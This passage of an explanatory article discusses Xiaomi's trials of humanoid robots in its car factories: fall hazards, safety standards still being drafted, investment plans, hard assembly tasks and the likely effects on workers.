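Cutting the power to an ordinary industrial arm usually makes it safe because brakes hold its joints in place, but a humanoid that loses power can fall over. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term "actively controlled stability" for robots that need constant control to stay balanced.

If Xiaomi's new 66-kilogram robot toppled stiffly, like a uniform pole, its head would hit the floor at about 7 meters per second (25 kilometers an hour). In practice it would probably crumple and land more slowly, but it could still badly hurt someone.

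Factories already use collaborative robots, which work close to people and limit the force of any contact. But limiting the force of an arm doesn't protect someone if a humanoid falls on them. The usual alternative is a barrier around the robot. Daniel Diez, chief business officer of the American robot maker Agility Robotics, said that nobody can put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

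Agility designed its latest humanoid, Digit 5, to work without barriers. When its sensors detect people nearby, the robot can stop or sit down to avoid a collision. Sitting helps because a seated robot has less far to fall, but sitting down takes time, and a robot whose motors have just failed can't do it in a controlled way. Claims Journal reports that humanoids with legs remain less predictable and riskier around people than similar machines on wheels.

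### Standards are still in draft

Existing international standards don't fully cover humanoid robots in factories. According to the British standards body BSI, the standard for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of a robot moving around, the one for driverless trucks excludes machines that have to balance to stay upright, and the one for service robots doesn't apply to industry.

A new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill that gap for balancing robots in workplaces closed to the public, but it is still a committee draft. Work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, so it should be published around mid-2028. It covers only the robot itself. A planned second part will cover how a factory installs and uses the robot, which matters just as much at a station with carts, racks and people.

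In August, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also proposed setting at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The standards would include ways to test what a robot can do and how well it copes with industrial conditions. Xinhua notes that dust and reflections can interfere with a robot's sensors, and that continuous work puts heavy demands on cooling and parts.

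On 2 December, MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) proposed nine mandatory standards. They include electrical and mechanical safety requirements for humanoids and rules for ethical design, Xinhua reported. The public can comment until 9 December, but only on whether to start developing the standards, and the binding rules will come later.

Until then, Xiaomi has to decide for itself how much protection is enough. A safety worker stood by during the eight-hour run, which suggests that the company wasn't ready to leave the robots alone. eWEEK notes that factory trials usually start with people nearby to handle problems, so the precaution doesn't count against Xiaomi. But the robot could fall on anyone close enough to free a jammed cover. For routine use, Xiaomi would need a safe way to stop the robot before anyone approaches, and one person would have to look after several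 stations.

### Xiaomi's five-year plan

In late 2025, Lei first predicted that Xiaomi's factories would use humanoids on a large scale within five years, and he repeated the forecast in March 2026. That puts the deadline around the end of 2030 or early 2031. He hasn't said how many robots he means, so even a few hundred might count. He also wants to bring them into homes, a market he thinks could become worth a trillion yuan.

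Xiaomi's president, Lu Weibing, has said that humanoids are still some distance from mass commercialization, eWeek reported in August. But Xiaomi can use robots in its own factories long before they are good or cheap enough to sell.

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Xiaomi spent 105.5 billion yuan on research and development from 2021 to 2025 and plans to spend more than 200 billion over the next five years, according to Gasgoo. Although the five-year total would nearly double, the annual average would be just over 40 billion at the planned minimum, compared with 33.1 billion spent in 2025. More than 60 billion yuan should go to AI over the next three years, but that has to pay for language models and smart manufacturing as well as robots, and Xiaomi hasn't published the robots' share.

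The Chinese government is also pushing for faster adoption. In June, MIIT and the regulator of state-owned companies launched a program that aims to have humanoids in regular use in selected settings by the end of 2026, along with the capacity to deploy them on a scale of ten thousand.

### Which jobs will stay hard?

IT之家 reported in November that unnamed analysts expect wiring and cabin assembly to remain difficult for humanoids in the near term. A car's wiring harness is a branching bundle of cables. Each branch can bend differently, and moving one can drag another out of place, whereas a console side cover mainly sags and twists. The worker also has to push in connectors that may be out of sight and feel or hear them click.

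To fit parts in the cabin, a worker has to lean through a door opening and work in a cramped space without scratching anything. A humanoid would have to keep its balance, as it does when reaching into a deep bin, while working as precisely as it does when loading a nut. Its arms may also block its view.

The same report says one car maker could fully automate assembly by 2030. That is hard to reconcile with the warning about wiring, unless the car maker redesigns its cars to eliminate the difficult jobs. Shorter harnesses with fewer connectors, for example, would help ordinary machines as well as humanoids.

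XPeng plans to use its first commercial robots in its stores rather than in a factory, as shopping guides and sales assistants from early 2027, according to eWeek's *China’s XPENG Plans Humanoid Robot Mass Production by 2026*. A robot shop assistant can pause or repeat itself without delaying a line of cars, though it has to be safe around customers.

### What would happen to the workers?

Xiaomi hasn't published how many people worked at the three stations before the robots arrived, or what those people do now. The direct effect on jobs so far is probably very small, since the robots are still in trials and at least one shift needed a safety worker.

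Prather and Keller's report suggests that humanoids will "displace" people rather than "replace" them, by taking over menial tasks while people move to more valuable ones. At a South Carolina factory of the German parts maker Schaeffler, for example, an Agility robot took over carrying bins, and the worker who had done it became a supervisor. One promotion is weak evidence of what happens when a factory brings in hundreds of robots, because it won't need hundreds of supervisors.

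In the cost example, each station needs a quarter of a worker's time, so ten stations that used to need ten people would need two and a half. If the factory keeps all ten and output stays the same, it saves nothing on wages and still has to pay for the robots. It saves money only if the surplus workers leave, fill vacancies or help the company make more cars. Xiaomi's car deliveries grew 28% in a year, so it could plausibly absorb these workers for a while, but a car maker with flat sales would find that harder.

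Labor shortages strengthen the case for robots. If nobody will take a job, a robot displaces no one, and the factory loses production without the robot. Shortages also push up wages, which makes robots more competitive. But Xiaomi has released no figures on vacancies or staff turnover at its car factory, so it is unclear whether a shortage is part of why it uses humanoids.
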